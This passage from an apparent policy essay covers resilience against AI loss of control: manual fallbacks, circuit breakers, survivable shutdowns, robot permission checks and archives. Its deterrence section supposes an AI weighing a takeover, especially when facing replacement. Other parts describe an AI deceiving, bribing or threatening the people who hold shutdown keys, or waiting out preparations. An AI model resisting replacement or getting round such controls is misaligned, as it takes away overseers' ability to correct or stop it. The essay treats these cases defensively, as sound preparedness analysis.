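Stockpiles do little against a slow decline. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, distinguishes a society's capacities to cope with a shock, adapt over time, and transform its institutions. Food reserves help a society cope, but reversing gradual disempowerment would mostly require the capacities to adapt and transform.

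People would also need to be able to do essential work themselves. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends that infrastructure operators keep older or manual ways to run their systems, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. This has worked on a small scale. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand.

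Manual controls are useless unless people know how to use them. Suppose a water system needs 600 trained operators to run without AI, and 8% of them retire or lose their skills each year. Training 48 people a year would keep the number steady. Giving operators enough practice is harder. US pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. A similar rule could require operators to run part of the water system by hand several times a year.

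Legal authority can also fade through disuse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may still keep effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. One way to protect all three would be to make every grant of authority to an AI system expire after, say, two years, and to let officials renew it only after running the service without AI for a week. The renewal could still become a formality, especially if the officials asked the same AI whether to renew it.

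Competition is the main obstacle to keeping spare staff and old equipment, because a company that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. Jackson argues that the opposite could happen if AI accidents become common, because the benefit left after paying for the accidents is what counts in the long run.

In Jackson's example, a country that adopts advanced AI late but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader. Suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents, for a net gain of 5. The follower starts three years later and loses only 90.25, for a net gain of 9.75. Its total passes the leader's once the follower has used AI for a little over three years.

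This is a reasonable argument for firms and countries that expect frequent, damaging accidents. It is weaker where accidents are rare or mostly harm other people, and it assumes that the leader can't use a three-year head start to shut everyone else out. Jackson deliberately sets aside such extreme scenarios. If careful companies did lose out to their competitors, governments would have to require every company to have fallbacks.

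### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are automatic cutoffs proposed for accidental loss of control. Gruetzemacher compares them to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor and the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. The cutoffs could work at several levels. A company might limit how fast its AI systems can act, a national regulator might be able to stop AI systems across an industry, and governments might agree in advance on how to disconnect systems that operate across borders.

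In Jackson's example, an AI purchasing agent mistakenly orders thousands of parts instead of one, and a limit on orders per hour contains the damage until someone notices. Such limits could also prevent chain reactions. In the earlier example of a network where each failure causes 0.9 more on average, halving that average would cut the total from 10 failures to about 1.8.

Gruetzemacher thinks people could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. But they respond to speed, so a gradual loss of control could easily fail to trigger them. US stock exchanges, for example, pause trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day. An index that fell 0.5% a day for 100 trading days would lose 39% of its value without triggering a pause.

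A circuit breaker for gradual disempowerment would have to respond to a set level rather than a sudden change. For example, a city might automatically halt further automation of its water system once fewer than 600 people could run it by hand. This would be politically harder than a trading halt, because it would stop something that seemed to be working well, and the stop might last for years.

Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers that disconnect AI systems if they fail. That is sensible for a trading program. In a hospital or power grid that could no longer work without AI, disconnecting it might be more dangerous than leaving it connected, so the manual fallbacks have to be in place first.

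### Making a shutdown survivable

Against a hostile AI, preparation serves a different purpose, which is to make the network and power shutdowns in Gruetzemacher's containment plan easier to order. Leaders will be reluctant to order them if they could kill many of their own citizens. They could do so sooner if people would still have food, medicine and essential power.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Let *p* be the chance that an AI is about to take over, *s* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *L* the deaths from a takeover and *K* the deaths from the shutdown. Counting only deaths, a shutdown is worthwhile if:

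*p* × *s* × *L* > *K*

Suppose a takeover would kill 4 billion people, close to Greenblatt's average guess, and a shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. If the shutdown would kill 500 million people, leaders should order it only if the chance of a takeover exceeds 25%. If preparations cut deaths from the shutdown to 10 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

But leaders who acted on a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would be wrong 199 times out of 200, and each mistake would kill 10 million people. No government would or should do this repeatedly. Preparing limited measures, such as cutting some networks for a few days, is therefore more useful, because leaders might be able to order them on weak evidence without killing many people.

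Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start preparing because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) modeled a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure and estimated that yields of four major crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers still had some fuel and fertilizer, and by 35–48% once these ran out.

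Those losses would be terrible, but the world feeds about a third of its crop calories to animals, and people could eat much of that instead. In a shutdown lasting weeks, moving food would be a bigger problem than growing it. Trucks need fuel, and shops need a way to take payment.

Local reserves would give people more time. A person needs about 0.6 kilograms of wheat a day for 2,100 calories, so a city of a million people would need about 37,000 tonnes for 60 days. At $250 a tonne, the wheat would cost about $9 per person. Storing, milling and distributing it would cost more, and people would also need water and a way to cook. *No Place to Hide?* found that self-sufficiency in food and decentralized supplies help against many kinds of catastrophe, though they can conflict with other protections.

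**Medicine and power.** Some medicines are harder to store than wheat. Insulin typically lasts only about a month once opened or unrefrigerated. Hospitals and water pumps would need local power that works without the grid or the internet. Gruetzemacher notes that cold countries might be particularly vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter, so the same shutdown could be much deadlier then than in summer.

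### The November 2026 outages

A series of technology failures in November 2026 shows, on a small scale, the harm that disruption can cause. According to Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), problems at Microsoft interrupted email and other workplace tools worldwide. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network then stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems.

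The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. A later version of the article, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), also mentions a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages, because companies are rushing to fix software flaws that AI tools have found, and hurried fixes can cause new faults.

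Recovery took longer than the failures. Airlines were still canceling and delaying flights after the four-hour stop had ended. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports that the disruption also set off panic buying. In a real shutdown, panic buying could empty shops before any food shortage began.

Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had started installing over the summer. A similar defect could go unnoticed in a backup system for months, which is a good reason to test fallbacks by using them. The outages are otherwise weak evidence about a deliberate shutdown, which would hit many services at once and might last for weeks, because in November each organization could rely on others that were still working.

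### Who could give the order?

Supplies would not help if officials couldn't decide what to shut down. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments also rely heavily on AI companies to detect these incidents. The report recommends shared definitions, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly a legal duty to report dangerous incidents.

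Smith and colleagues report that some participants in RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise thought machines would need physical shutdown switches because an AI might have compromised the software. Participants also wanted estimates of the social and economic harm their emergency measures would cause, and two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights.

A system built to contain a rogue AI by disconnecting networks could also help a dictator isolate opponents. This risk is serious because governments already shut down the internet to suppress protests. Independent courts and strict time limits might reduce it, but time limits could also force people to reconnect the networks before they had removed the AI.

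Jackson points out that local officials need clear legal powers too. Firefighters may cut the power to a burning building, but it is less clear who may cut the power to a data center when an AI agent running there is disrupting the city's infrastructure. One data center may also run systems for many customers, so operators need a way to stop one system without stopping hospital records or emergency calls.

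### Would resilience deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher claims that resilience would also deter hostile AI systems. An AI considering a takeover would have to expect that people were able and willing to shut down whatever it depended on. This would make success less certain, so the AI might not try.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and its present situation at 40. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40%. Preparations that cut its chance from 60% to 30% would deter it. But if its developers were about to replace it, it might value its present situation at only 5, and would then attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 5%. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems facing replacement may take large risks.

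An AI could also respond by waiting until people had neglected their preparations, persuading officials to abandon them, or gaining influence so gradually that nobody would order a shutdown. Preparations have to be public to deter anyone, but publishing them lets the AI learn what it has to defeat.

Deterrence also requires an AI that judges its chances well. A system as reckless as the models in the 2026 break-ins might ignore a credible threat. And deterrence can't prevent an accidental loss of control, because in that case no system is planning anything.

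There is no experimental evidence that resilience deters AI systems, so deterrence should count only as a possible extra benefit. The case for making shutdowns survivable is stronger, because it depends mostly on how human leaders behave.

### Limits that an AI can't argue with

Some preparations could make a hostile AI less persistent. Gruetzemacher suggests building a hardware check into robots so that they stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from computers that people control. Power stations would keep physical shutdown controls that no hacker could override, and restarting a station would require two people to be present.

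If each permission lasted a week, robots that an AI had seized would stop within a week, and people with an ordinary store of food could outlast the active danger from them. This would turn part of a persistent catastrophe into a short one, which is much easier to survive.

These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so they might hold even against an AI much more intelligent than people. But people would hold the keys, and an AI could deceive, bribe or threaten them. It could also build its own robots without the check, or use robots from a country that didn't require it. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain a danger, and that it is unclear which organization could find and close all the other gaps.

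### Storing knowledge for a recovery

If these defenses failed and civilization collapsed, survivors would need knowledge as well as food. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, an online forum post, compares ways to store that knowledge and gives rough estimates of how long they would last.

| Storage | Estimated lifetime | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
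| CDs | About 50 years in good conditions | Survivors may lose the technology to read them |
| Archival tape (DOTS) | 200 to more than 2,000 years | Possibly hard to buy |
| Paper | More than 500 years in good conditions | Bulky, and needs to stay dry |
| Arctic World Archive | More than 1,000 years | Hard to reach |
| Microsoft's Project Silica (glass) | More than 10,000 years | Requires advanced machines to write and read |

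Paper looks like the best choice for storing knowledge for the first few centuries because anyone who knows the language can read it. Digital storage could hold far more, but survivors would have to rebuild much of modern technology before they could use it. Commenters on the post also suggest engraving metal, though cheap metals corrode and people may melt down expensive ones. Many copies in different places would protect against fire and theft better than one very durable copy.

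Archives on the Moon would last much longer. In *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger propose burying data and human DNA there for a civilization that might arise on Earth perhaps 100 million years after people die out. Markings on the surface would show where to look. In 2019, an Israeli lander carrying a 30-million-page library on thin metal discs crashed on the Moon, and the library's makers think the discs probably survived.

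An archive on the Moon would do almost nothing for human survivors, who would have to rebuild a space program before they could read it. The plan depends on another intelligent species evolving, finding the archive and wanting to bring people back. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach the Moon too.

### Would survivors rebuild the same danger?

A recovered civilization might develop advanced AI again, so the forum post proposes storing alignment research and building havens where researchers could continue it. Organizers would list the researchers to evacuate and choose places where some residents could grow or catch enough food for everyone, leaving the others free to do research. They would have to buy and partly occupy these places before the catastrophe.

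One commenter argues that a collapse could help AI safety. Building AI requires expensive chips and huge amounts of electricity, while theoretical alignment work needs little more than paper, so survivors might make progress on alignment long before they could build dangerous AI.

This argument is doubtful. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on large models, which could not continue without working computers. Theories developed without those experiments might not fit the kind of AI people later built. A haven's residents might also have to spend nearly all their time farming, and each generation would have to persuade the next to continue work that would have no practical use for centuries. Another commenter worried that someone who believed the argument might try to cause a collapse. Even if the argument were right, that person would kill huge numbers of people for a very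 uncertain benefit.

The cause of the collapse would affect what survivors learned from it. They might ban AI after an obvious AI attack, but see no reason to after a nuclear war or a confused series of failures. People also stop heeding warnings over time. In northeastern Japan, old stone tablets carry warnings not to build homes near the sea. The village of Aneyoshi followed the warning on its tablet and its houses escaped the 2011 tsunami, but many other communities had built on low ground despite past disasters.

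Archivists could leave instructions for making advanced chips out of their collections and include an account of what went wrong. This might slow the return of AI, but survivors could study old machines, and competing countries would have the same reasons to build AI as they do today. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery should preserve people's ability to change course, and that restoring infrastructure while concentrating power would not be enough. Working courts, elections and treaties might do more to prevent a second catastrophe than stored alignment research.

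### Objections to investing in resilience

People who feel protected may take more risks, so if governments had food reserves and shutdown plans, AI companies might find it easier to justify releasing dangerous systems. In the extinction formula, preparations that halved *e* would still reduce the total risk unless *c* at least doubled. Seat belts are a partial precedent. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safety rules by driving more dangerously, but later research found that seat belts still saved many lives.

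The comparison is less reassuring for disempowerment. Food reserves wouldn't make it less likely, so any extra risk-taking they encouraged would have no offsetting benefit. Governments could reduce such risk-taking by making AI companies pay for the damage they cause, whatever preparations others have made.

Resilience could also take money away from prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers. A small budget may be better spent on just one. Prevention also avoids the many disasters that would kill people without threatening humanity's survival. It probably deserves most of the money spent on the risk of a hostile superintelligence, which might defeat every later defense.

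Gruetzemacher says resilience is easier to achieve politically than slowing AI development. But Gruetzemacher also says that no country has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe, which suggests that a lack of opposition isn't enough to make governments prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for.

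The most serious objection is that none of these preparations would work against an AI far more capable than humans. An AI that controlled governments and factories could cancel the drills, empty the food stores and take over the switches. Keeping people fed also wouldn't make the last resorts that Vermeer studied any more reliable.

But the first dangerous system may be much weaker. It might depend on a few data centers, make mistakes, or cause harm without opposing anyone. A society that could do without those data centers for a month would have a much better chance of stopping it. Many of these preparations would also help in a pandemic, a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they could be worth making even if no AI ever attempted a takeover.
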